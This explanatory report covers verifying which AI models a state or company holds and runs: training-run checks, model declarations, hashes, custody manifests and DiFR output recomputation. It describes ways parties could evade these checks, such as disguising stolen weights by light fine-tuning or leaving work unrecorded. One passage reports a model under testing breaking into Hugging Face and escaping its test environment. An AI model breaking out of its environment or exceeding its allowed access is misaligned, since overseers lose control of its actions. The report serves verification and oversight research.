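# Verifying which AI models a state or company holds and runs

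## Why checking training runs can miss a model

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems. Each party to such an agreement would need a way to check that the others keep the rules. Most of the proposed checks concern how many chips were used to train a model and for how long. An alternative is to check which finished models a state or company holds and which of them it runs. A finished model is a file, so someone can get one by copying it instead of training it, and checks on training can miss the copy.

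### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the network in batches, and after each batch a program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After thousands or millions of updates, the weights hold more or less everything the model has learned. Inference means using the finished model, by loading the weights onto chips and entering a prompt to get an answer. It requires the weights, some software and far fewer chips than training did, but not the training data or the developer's permission.

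Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training compute of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a data-center AI chip, would need about ten years to perform that many operations. Training a projected model with ten trillion weights would require more than 400,000 H100s running for a year.

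AI governance has focused on large training runs largely because they are hard to hide and easy to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute useful for governance. Large clusters are detectable because they hold thousands of specialized chips and draw a lot of power. Chips are physical, so a government can keep them from people. Their output is measurable, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, adds that frontier AI requires compute and estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. But the 2024 paper also notes that restricting access to trained models is much harder than restricting access to chips.

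Lawmakers have also based rules on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared these regimes with the UK's looser approach and found that none of them imposes any obligation on inference.

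### How training-run verification works

Detailed technical proposals for verifying training runs go back to Shavit's paper. The design has three parts. On the chip, built-in control software pauses the computation at random moments and logs a hash of the weights in memory (a short value that identifies a file's contents without revealing them). At the data center, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights, and must show that re-running parts of it produces the logged weights. Along the supply chain, a registry records who owns each chip, so that inspectors can pick chips at random and nobody can build up a secret stockpile. A developer who wants to train a forbidden model must therefore use chips that the inspectors know about and explain the hashes those chips log.

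One incriminating chip is enough, so inspectors can work from a sample. Say a forbidden run takes H operations over T days, and each chip does a operations a day. The run then needs at least H/aT chips, which is a share H/aTC of an owner's C chips. A chip that logs f snapshots a day will have logged at least one during an inspection period of m days with probability 1 − e^(−fm). Multiplying the share by that probability gives q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip gives its owner away. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to sample, in each period, at least

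s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (m / T)

chips. The bigger the run, the larger q becomes and the fewer chips anyone has to look at. Shavit works through a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end, with 90 percent probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or some 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does the equivalent job for nuclear material, had 280 in 2021. The transcripts are the shakier part of the design: Shavit leaves open how to tell a genuine one from a good forgery.

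Later work added verification methods but still focused mostly on training. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, collected ten methods, among them satellite images, customs data, whistleblowers and chips that report on themselves. All ten are meant to detect unauthorized training or unauthorized data centers, and the paper leaves the detection of unauthorized inference to future work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain this focus in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They chose their example goals mainly because earlier work and available methods suited those goals, and they used the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger.

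The pattern continues in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which tabulates the measures in eight proposed agreements. The tables have rows for chip registries, factory inspections, kill switches and the rerunning of declared work, but none for an inventory of models. This is partly because the paper only considers agreements that rely on control of hardware.

### State A, State B and the copied file

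Suppose State A trains a model with 10^26 operations on registered chips. It reports the run and keeps the transcript, and inspectors find everything in order. State B then gets a copy of the weights. Its hackers might have stolen them, an employee might have carried them out on a drive, or A might have sent them as a favor to an ally. B now has the same model as A, but it has trained nothing. All its chips are registered, and inspectors correctly find no forbidden training run in its data centers.

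Shavit concedes that if a developer trains a model in breach of an agreement, its weights "may from then on be copied undetectably", and that people can run it on consumer graphics cards, because inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. The same is true of a model that was trained lawfully. Shavit calls the spread of finished models a major challenge in itself and puts it outside the paper's scope.

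The snapshots could still expose B if it ran the copied model on a chip with the logging software. The log would contain a hash of A's weights, and B would have to produce a training transcript that it doesn't have. (If A gave the model away, it could give the transcript away too.) But the sampling rate is suited to training runs, which are enormous. In one of Shavit's cases, an owner of 100,000 chips faces only about 60 inspections a year, because the training run would use about 4,000 chips. If B ran its copy on just 100 of 100,000 chips, the same 60 inspections would have a less than 6 percent chance of finding evidence in a year. Shavit also expects that some chips will have to stay exempt from logging until someone finds a reliable way to tell large-scale training from other heavy computing.

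An agreement that only limits training wouldn't need to go even that far. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that for a rule purely about AI development, a verifier can settle for knowing how much compute went into development and how much went into everything else. The verifier doesn't need to check whether the declarations about those other uses are accurate, and B's use of the copied model is one of them.

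Ansari describes a less extreme way around a training threshold than copying a model. A developer can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute at inference, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many answers to the same question. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then take 10^24. If B has A's weights and plenty of chips, it may also get more out of A's model this way than the reported training figure would suggest.

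### Three claims that sound alike

If training records can't establish which models B has, B will have to make a claim about them and support it with evidence. Three such claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

"We hold only these models" is a claim about possession, and it covers every storage device the party controls, anywhere. A hash can commit the party to the contents of each listed file, but it can't show that no unlisted file exists. Baker and colleagues mention that a large model's weights may take up terabytes, and in a separate cost estimate they price a two-terabyte drive at $90. A hidden model might therefore fit in a coat pocket, and it draws no power and gives off no heat in storage. Direct proof would mean searching every drive in the country. The alternatives are indirect, and consist of staff disclosing hidden models, intelligence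 work, or security around the original weights so tight that everyone can be confident no copy got out.

The claim that an output came from a listed model covers only that output. A party can prove it with a hash of the weights made beforehand, a record of the input and settings, and some way of tying these to the output. A verifier might repeat the computation and compare the results, or accept a cryptographic proof. Neither method shows which model produced the next output or whether there was undeclared work. A company could prove the origin of every answer its public service gives while its staff use an unlisted model on the next rack.

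The claim "Our chips run nothing else" covers all of a party's computing. To check it, the verifier needs a count of the chips, an account of how each one spent its time, and an independent measurement to check that account, such as the power drawn or the data passing between chips. The verifier also needs to know that the count includes every chip the party has. Even a flawless account of every chip-hour would not rule out an unlisted model file kept in offline storage.

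### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues provide the most useful framework for classifying these claims. They start from the IAEA's distinction between a declaration that is correct (what it lists is true) and one that is complete (it leaves nothing out), and divide each of these two categories in two. The framework applies to large-scale use of AI chips, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

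- **1A:** the declared uses are accurate. The party really did the training or inference it reports.
- **1B:** the declared uses comply with the rules. An honest report can still describe something forbidden.
- **2A:** the declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses.
- **2B:** there are no undeclared large-scale clusters.

If all four hold, all large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rules. Researchers still divide the work along these lines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, explicitly addresses 1A and 2A and does not address 1B.

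A regime built on this framework is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of being caught. Suppose the checks would catch a violation 90 percent of the time under 1A, 1B and 2A, but only 20 percent of the time under 2B. A sensible cheat would build a hidden cluster, and the regime would catch it only about 20 percent of the time. Better checks on 1A would not change that, but a second, independent check on 2B that also works 20 percent of the time would raise the chance of detection to 36 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of verification, each covering all four subgoals.

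They also note two exceptions to the rule. A hidden cluster may cost so much that the cheater prefers a cheaper but riskier route. A party could also commit a small violation under each of several subgoals that together add up to a large one. To guard against this, they suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold within each subgoal at half the overall figure.

The three claims fit the framework unevenly.

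| Claim | Subgoals that cover it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "This output came from a listed model" | 1A for the origin of the output; 1B for whether the rules permit that model | All other computing |
| "Our chips run nothing else" | 2A for declared clusters; 2B for undeclared ones | Small-scale use; files that no chip is running |
| "We hold only these models" | None | Possession itself |

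The last row follows from a deliberate choice by Baker and colleagues. They compared the inputs to AI by how specialized each one is and how much physical space it takes up. They chose to account for chips because chips are specialized and take up a lot of space, whereas stored data takes up little. Their comparison doesn't include finished weights, but weights on a drive are also stored data, so the same reasoning applies. The framework does have parties confidentially declare model weights when they report what their clusters did, but a copy that nobody runs uses no cluster and so would not appear in the report.

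How much this matters depends on what an agreement forbids. If it only forbids running unlisted models at scale, a dormant file breaks no rule, and 2A or 2B applies once its owner starts using it on thousands of chips. That is a reasonable bargain, but it has two weaknesses. First, Baker and colleagues say it isn't clear that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous, and their checks don't necessarily cover small-scale use. Second, the holder of a dormant copy can start it up on the day the agreement collapses, without a training run that would cause delay or alert others. An agreement that also covers the models a party holds therefore goes beyond what the four subgoals can check.

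Scher and Thiergart address the same difficulty for inference in their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that verifying how a model is used requires knowing of every running copy and applying the agreed oversight to each. Their preferred solution is to keep the weights inside a small number of closely monitored data centers. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, also says that monitoring every copy is difficult but may be feasible if developers can protect the weights from theft. In State B's case, the weights have already been stolen, and State A may not know it. If A hasn't noticed the theft, nobody has told the inspectors to look for a second copy or given them A's weights to compare with whatever B is running. Can checks on what other parties hold and run expose a stolen model before anyone notices the theft?

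## What a declaration of models has to contain

State B has to declare which models it holds and runs before anyone can check. No treaty requires such a declaration, but several governments require, or have required, companies to report on their models. Those rules are a useful starting point, partly because they show what a company could leave unreported.

### What governments already require

The US came closest to asking who possesses which models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are models with a wide range of uses that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The provisional threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies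 had to report their current and planned training, who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected the weights, and how their models had done in safety tests, even for models they had not released.

The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that companies report each quarter on the past three months and the next six. Companies would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions, and officials would have kept the answers confidential. The government would mostly have relied on what companies told it, though the law behind the order also allows inspections and sworn testimony. None of this reporting scheme survives. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional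 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. His June 2026 order sets up only a voluntary review, in which developers can give agencies access to a new model for 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

The 2023 order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, but only companies that were developing models, or intended to, had to answer the question about weights. A company that had bought or stolen a finished model and had no plans to train one would not have had to report it.

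Under the EU's AI Act, a provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of finding out that it will. The act's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, also allows the Commission to designate models that it discovers in other ways, and requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't have to identify a particular file. In practice, the provider submits a compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

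Lawyers disagree on whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that developers' duties begin when the first large training run starts. But a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that its developer never means to release might therefore fall outside the act altogether. The question arose in practice in the summer of 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such break-ins, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the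 act covers models that escape from a test environment.

The European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). That month it sent information requests to more than 30 providers. But in September it would not say which versions of the models in question were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

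California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and Huxiu notes that retraining counts toward the total. The largest of these developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, but a company could write this summary without listing its models. Developers must report on individual models only when they make new ones available to others. The attorney general can seek fines for missing or false reports, but the law does not provide for inspections.

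China's rules concern services. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023 and still apply, a company needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The agency publishes the names of the services and their companies. Officials also test a service's answers before accepting the filing, so China does more checking in advance than the other three systems, although most of it concerns content. The rules exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

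These four systems place duties on developers and sellers. A company that held a stolen model would therefore not have had to declare it under any of them if it trained no models of its own and kept the stolen one off the market.

Two proposals for national registries went somewhat further, though neither became law. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a US registry of large models. In 2024 Elliot McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposed that developers register each frontier model's architecture, size, training compute and data. To enforce this, the government would require third parties to use only registered models, so the registry would work much like a list of permitted models.

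### An entry, field by field

Rival states would need more detail than any of these systems collects. Suppose State A declares the model from the previous section, which it trained with 10^26 operations, and suppose the model has a trillion weights. The entry might look like this:

| Field | What State A enters | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | A dated hash of the weight files, saved in an agreed format | Fixes which model the entry describes |
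| Architecture and size | Type of network; one trillion weights of two bytes each | Gives the expected file size and memory use |
| Claimed origin | A's own training run, with its number in A's training records | Ties the model to a run that inspectors know |
| Parent model | None | Links a derived model to its source |
| Sites | Two data centers that run it and one backup store | Tells inspectors where to expect copies |
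| Inference code | Hash of the program that runs the model, plus number format and settings | Needed for reproducing an output |
| Surrounding software | Hashes of the programs that give the model tools, memory and instructions | Identifies the whole system |

Some fields check each other. A trillion weights of two bytes each should fill two terabytes. For a standard network, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A's model should therefore have seen about 17 trillion tokens. If A's training records show five trillion, one of the figures is wrong. (Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, and for those the formula takes just the weights in use.)

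The claimed origin is the field most likely to expose State B's theft. B has to say where its copy of A's model came from, and it has no training run of that size to cite. If B says it trained the model, the inspectors' records of its chips will contradict the claim. If B says it downloaded the model from a public release, anyone can look for the file. B could declare and carry out a large sham training run and present the stolen weights as the result, but that would take as much computing as honest training. These checks work even if A hasn't noticed the theft, but they require good training records, so an inventory works best alongside training-run verification. They also require B to list the model, and B may omit it.

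A false origin is easy to declare because developers rarely bind their claims about training data, code and security scans cryptographically to the files they describe. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe this gap and propose a gate that would check for such evidence before weights, adapters or software packages enter a trusted system. In a treaty, the equivalent would be one signed record containing the hash of the weights and the number of the training run, so that a party can't later attach the same run to another model.

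For the parent field, the parties must agree on what counts as derivation. The networking company Cisco proposes that two models share provenance only if a chain of derivation connects their weights. The chain can be direct, pass through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), or involve a mechanical change such as compression. Distillation is hard to record in an inventory because a party may have distilled a model that it only accessed over the internet, in which case it can't supply a hash of that model's weights. It would make more sense to list distillation on a separate line, as "trained on outputs of". Whether a verifier can test either entry is a separate problem that calls for statistical comparison of the models themselves.

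The last two fields both matter. Small differences in inference code can change a model's output, so a later attempt to reproduce that output could fail even if the declarer did nothing wrong. The surrounding software, often called a scaffold, matters because the same weights can do much more when a program lets them search the web, run code or work on a task in a loop.

### How a hash identifies a file

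SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. It works like this:

1. The program reads the file as a string of bits, adds padding and a note of the original length, and cuts the result into blocks of 64 bytes.
2. It starts from a fixed 256-bit value and mixes the first block into it through 64 rounds of additions, shifts and logical operations.
3. It mixes the second block into the result, then the third, and so on.
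4. The value left after the last block is the hash.

The weights of A's model take up about 31 billion blocks. Changing a single weight changes one block, and about half the bits of the value computed from it. That value goes into the next step, so the difference carries through every block that follows. Similarly, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit in a computer's memory. Nobody knows how to control the result, so finding a different file with the same hash would take around 2^256 attempts, which is infeasible.

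Any change to a model's weights changes its hash, so once A has handed over a hash, it can't swap in another model and claim that was the one it declared. But if B has stolen A's model, it can change one weight by a trivial amount, and its copy will behave just as A's does but have an unrelated hash. Comparing the hashes in two declarations will therefore expose a thief only if it lists an exact copy.

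Even honest parties can get different hashes for the same model, because saving the weights in another order or file format changes the bytes. A treaty would therefore have to prescribe one format for hashing. Large models also come in many files. OpenSSF Model Signing, an industry specification, handles collections of files in any format, according to the security company HiddenLayer. One way to cover a collection is to hash each piece, then hash the hashes in pairs until a single value remains. If A cuts its two terabytes into one-megabyte pieces, there are two million pieces and 21 levels of pairing. A can later prove that a piece belongs to the declared model by showing only that piece and 21 hashes (672 bytes), which keeps the rest of the model private.

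A hash hides a long file better than a short field. Nobody can guess a trillion weights, but a model has few plausible parent models, and a rival could hash the name of each until one matched. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to a short field before hashing it. Doing this to the weights would be a mistake, because two parties holding the same file would then report different hashes, and comparing the hashes would not reveal even exact copies.

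A hash also can't show that the file is a working model, because even a two-terabyte file of random numbers has a hash. Linking the committed file to a data center's outputs requires other methods.

### Counting one model

It isn't obvious how many entries A's model should have. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Say A keeps 100 checkpoints and trains the last one further to make 20 fine-tuned versions for uses such as chat and programming. It then compresses each of these in two ways by storing the weights with fewer bits, which adds 40 files. Staff and customers also make 500 adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify a model when loaded with it.

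That comes to 660 files (the numbers are invented but realistic). But an adapter usually works with any version that has the same structure. If each of the 500 adapters works with all 60 of the fine-tuned and compressed versions, A can run 30,000 combinations, plus 160 models without an adapter. A therefore has one model, 660 or 30,160, depending on how models are counted.

A declaration could list every file. The hashes for all 660 files would total about 21 kilobytes, and software could send each hash when it saves the file. An individual draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force already provides for signing both full-precision and compressed weights. But researchers create and delete files all day, and a checkpoint that someone forgot to declare looks the same as one that someone hid. Treating every omission as a breach would soon cause the agreement to collapse,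 while excusing omissions would let a cheater pass off hidden files as mistakes.

A declaration could list families of models, which is roughly how the EU counts them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a section on a model's lifecycle. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does to a model after its first large training run counts as part of the same model, so A's versions would be a single model. An outsider who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute.

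For A's model, a third of the original training compute is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. If State B fine-tunes its stolen copy with 10^24 operations, or 1 percent of the original compute, it would not count as the provider of a new model. Using this rule in a treaty would be a serious mistake, because light retraining is an easy way to disguise a copy, though the rule may be sensible for a small business that adapts someone else's product. A treaty should count every derived model as part of the family, whoever made it, and add the parent's training compute to the child's. It also has to allow for models with two parents, since developers can merge the weights of different models.

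Even if model families are well defined, a declaration that lists only families would let A fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards without having to disclose the result.

**A declaration could list only the models in use.** A may have 12 versions and a few dozen adapters in use at any time, so the list would be short, and inspectors could compare it with what A's chips are doing. But it would leave out all the stored checkpoints, as well as a stolen model that B keeps on a drive for later.

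Combining all three is probably the best compromise. Each model family gets an entry with a log of hashes that the owner can add to but not edit. The owner also marks which files it may run and which adapters it may load with them. Identical copies share a hash, so they need no extra entries and appear only under sites. The parties could set a compute threshold to exclude student projects, provided that each model's total includes its parent's compute. Otherwise B's 10^24-operation retraining would fall below the threshold.

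### Commitments during training, approval before use

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026 working draft) describes a stricter version of such rules. It sets out a verification system for the US, China and other states that assume the worst of each other, and gives examples of rules they might agree to. Under one, each party reports its AI systems during and after training. It gives at least one independent body hashes of every checkpoint, the training data used between checkpoints, and the scaffolds and everything else it uses for inference. The body never sees the contents. Under another, a party can't deploy a system, even for use only by its own staff, until the system is on a permitted list, which might require passing a standard set of tests.

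Committing during training, unlike filing a yearly inventory, makes it harder for a thief to claim that it trained a stolen model. Suppose B steals A's finished model in June and claims to have trained it between January and May. To support that claim, B would need a series of hashes that the independent body received in those months, which it doesn't have. Dated commitments don't solve Shavit's problem of forged training records, but they force a forger to plan ahead. B could still start a sham training run after the theft, or steal A's early checkpoints as they appear and commit slightly altered versions.

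The approval rule closes the gap the EU faced in 2026, when the models that caused the damage were still in testing. But a system must pass tests before anyone may run it, and testing it requires running it, so the parties would need an exemption for testing. They would have to define it narrowly, for example as work in a sealed data center with no outside connection. A loose definition would reopen the gap, since a developer could describe months of internal use as an extended test.

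Requiring approval for each model hash could create a lot of paperwork. Any change to the weights produces a new hash, so a developer who updates 20 versions every week would need 1,040 approvals a year. Regulators could approve small updates automatically and retest only occasionally, but someone would have to define "small", and even brief fine-tuning is enough to remove safeguards.

A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a fault in the checking software, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. A cheater who expects to get away with blaming a glitch has less reason to comply. Cankaya's draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on a series of steps, each with more disclosure, that must end in a finding of error or malice. This would also help with forgotten checkpoints.

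Even a perfect list of permitted models controls only which models run, not how they are used. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or help with a biological weapon.

### Custody manifests

So far the declaration is a record that the party must choose to follow. Technology companies are working on building some of the rules into the model's storage. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from an industry body called the Agentic AI Foundation, describes one method, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for commercial cases where a customer wants to run a confidential model on its own machines and the developer wants to stop the customer from taking the weights.

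The developer encrypts the weights and supplies them with a manifest, a signed document that identifies the model and the software allowed to run it. A custodian, who also signs the manifest, operates a service that holds the decryption key. When the customer's machine requests the key, the service sends a one-time challenge. The machine must respond with an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware about the software it has loaded. If the attestation matches the manifest, the service encrypts the key so that only that machine can read it, which stops anyone from passing off another machine's response as their own. If the machine doesn't renew its permission before it expires, it must stop running the model and wipe the key.

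In the article's small demonstration, the service released a key for a request with the approved software and refused one with altered software. Both requests used simulated attestation and a placeholder key, so the demonstration tested the decision rule but not the hardware. The reference software also passed 91 of its own conformance tests, some of which covered how manifests handle derived models. The specification has not yet reached version 1.0.

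In a treaty, manifests could make two of the fields in a declaration partly self-enforcing. A model that unlocks only for listed inference code on listed machines is hard to run anywhere else, and the key service's log would show when and where each copy started up. But the foundation warns that approved software isn't necessarily safe. A program that can export the weights will still be able to do so after attestation. The arrangement also depends on chips that report their own state accurately. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial chips for this, because a government might be able to tamper with products made by its own companies.

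Manifests also do nothing about a copy that has already leaked. If State B has A's unencrypted weights, it needs no key and will never contact the service. Custody controls can make theft less likely and might alert A when someone tries to get a key for the wrong machine, but they can't find a stolen model.

### How much the other side gets to see

A party could give the verifier the contents of its models, leave them with a third party, or hand over nothing but hashes.

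Full disclosure gives the verifier the weights, so it can run any test it likes, but it also leaves the verifier with a copy of the model. If the agreement is meant to stop powerful models from spreading, full disclosure defeats that purpose, and no developer would accept it anyway. Even descriptions of models are sensitive when collected in bulk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details in federal systems, even under a voluntary scheme, could attract attackers.

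Escrow means depositing a copy of a model with someone both sides accept, who opens it only under agreed conditions. A party then can't block an investigation by refusing to cooperate or claiming to have lost the file. To reduce the risk of theft, the parties could encrypt the copy and split the key so that several of them must agree to open it. But the escrow site would hold every participant's best models, which would make it an extremely valuable target for spies. Cankaya rules out this kind of storage by requiring that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form".

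Commitment reveals the least, because the verifier holds only a few kilobytes of hashes, from which a thief would learn almost nothing. When a question comes up, the owner loads the file into a secure environment inside its own data center, where the verifier's equipment confirms the hash, runs the agreed test and reports only the result. Commitment is therefore the best choice for the weights, code and scaffolds. The owner can disclose the remaining fields, such as size, origin and sites, to the verifier in confidence, because inspectors could do little with hashes of them.

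Commitment depends on the owner's cooperation. Suppose A suspects B and asks to compare one of B's models with its own, and B replies that it deleted the file last year. The hash remains, but nobody can use it to tell whether the models are similar. A declaration must therefore require owners to keep every committed file for a set number of years, and treat failure to produce one as a breach. The cost of storage doesn't justify deleting files. At the $90 that Baker and colleagues allow for a two-terabyte drive, the weights of all 100 of A's checkpoints would fit on $9,000 worth of drives.

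## Confirming that a declared model produced the outputs

The hash in State B's declaration identifies a file, but it doesn't show that B's data centers use that file. Suppose B trains and declares a modest model, then answers requests with the model it copied from State A. To catch this, inspectors have to link particular outputs to the declared weights. They can rerun some of the computations and compare the results, ask B for a cryptographic proof, or rely on signed statements from B's chips.

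All these methods compare B's outputs with B's own declared model, so they work without A's weights and before anyone suspects a theft. They can show that an output did not come from the declared model, but not what produced it. If B declares the stolen model but lies about its origin, the model's outputs will match the declaration and B will pass. To detect that lie, inspectors need the training records described earlier or a comparison with A's model.

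### Repeating a sample of the work

Recomputation is a kind of audit, in which B keeps a record of every response and inspectors check a few:

1. B's servers record the prompt, the response, the declared model and software, and the settings. These include the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
2. B hashes each record and sends the hashes to the verifier, perhaps every hour.
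3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and B has to produce the matching records.
4. A machine loads the declared weights, confirms their hash and processes the same prompt again.
5. The verifier compares the new result with the recorded one.

B must hand over the hashes before it learns which records the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could answer every request with A's model and prepare honest records only for the sample. Cankaya also samples randomly from records the party has already committed to, mainly because checking everything would take too many resources.

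A small sample is enough to catch regular cheating. Let s be the share of responses that inspectors check and k the number of false responses, meaning those that the declared model didn't produce. Each false response escapes the sample with probability 1 − s, so the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If inspectors check 0.1 percent of responses and B has produced 3,000 false ones, P is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. It would be 63 percent for 1,000 false responses and 99 percent for about 4,600. P doesn't depend on the total number of responses. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, inspectors would need to rerun 10,000 of them daily, and they would probably catch B within a day even if only 0.03 percent of its responses were false.

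Sampling is less likely to catch occasional cheating. B could produce 300 false responses with a 74 percent chance of going undetected, and those might be enough to help someone build a biological weapon. The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false response. If it does so only half the time, B could produce about 6,000 before its risk of detection reached 95 percent. The sample can only include work that B has recorded, so B could avoid this check by leaving a job unrecorded.

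### Why honest reruns differ

The two results often differ even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, those other requests can also change which part processes a token.

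The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model picks, and the rest of the response then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different answers.

If both sides use the same chips, software that always adds numbers in the same order solves the problem, and the verifier can require an exact match. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports a slowdown of about 5 percent. But the verifier might not have the same chips as B, and B might not want to rewrite its software, so a test that tolerates rounding differences is useful.

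DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is such a test. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If ℓ is a token's score, g its noise and T the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), the total is

z = ℓ + T × g

The seed determines the noise, so a verifier who uses B's seed gets the same noise as B. If B is honest, any difference in the totals must then come from rounding in the scores.

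The verifier feeds the recorded text into the declared model in one go and gets the totals for every position, which is often three to five times faster than generating the response again. This also prevents one changed token from spoiling the comparison for all the later ones. At each position, the verifier subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. Suppose the totals are 12.40 for "river", 12.38 for "stream" and 9.10 for "bank". If B's response has "river", the gap is zero. If it has "stream", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily cause. If it has "bank", the gap is 3.30, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier caps extreme gaps, calculates the average gap over many tokens and compares it with the average from honest runs on machines it trusts.

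Someone other than B should choose the seeds, or B should at least commit to them in advance. Otherwise B could try thousands of seeds for each prompt and keep whichever response it preferred.

### What DiFR can detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using nine setups for each model and about a million tokens per setup. Some setups ran the declared model and settings on different chips or software. Others had one deliberate change, such as the wrong seed, a slightly higher temperature or weights compressed to 4 bits.

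More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest use. With 300 tokens, about the length of a short email, DiFR could tell the 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). Detecting compression of only the model's working memory, to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the basic score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when both sides used the same chips and software, but not when the researchers pooled honest results from different chips.

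These are hard cases because a compressed copy behaves much like the original. If B answered with A's model instead of its own, far more tokens should differ, and a single response might be enough to reveal the substitution. A lightly fine-tuned version of B's declared model would be harder to detect, and the experiment didn't test one. Such a version needs testing because it may lack the original's safeguards.

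False alarms could cause more trouble than missed cheating. The researchers measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which is reasonable for a company checking its supplier but would produce 100 false alarms a day if inspectors reran 10,000 responses daily. Averaging over many responses would reduce false alarms, but it could also hide a small number of false responses. If 3,000 of ten million responses are false, a sample of 10,000 will contain about three, too few to change the average much. Inspectors would need to judge each response separately, with a threshold so strict that one failure justifies an investigation. That looks feasible for detecting a completely different model, but they probably couldn't detect a slightly altered one until B had used it a lot.

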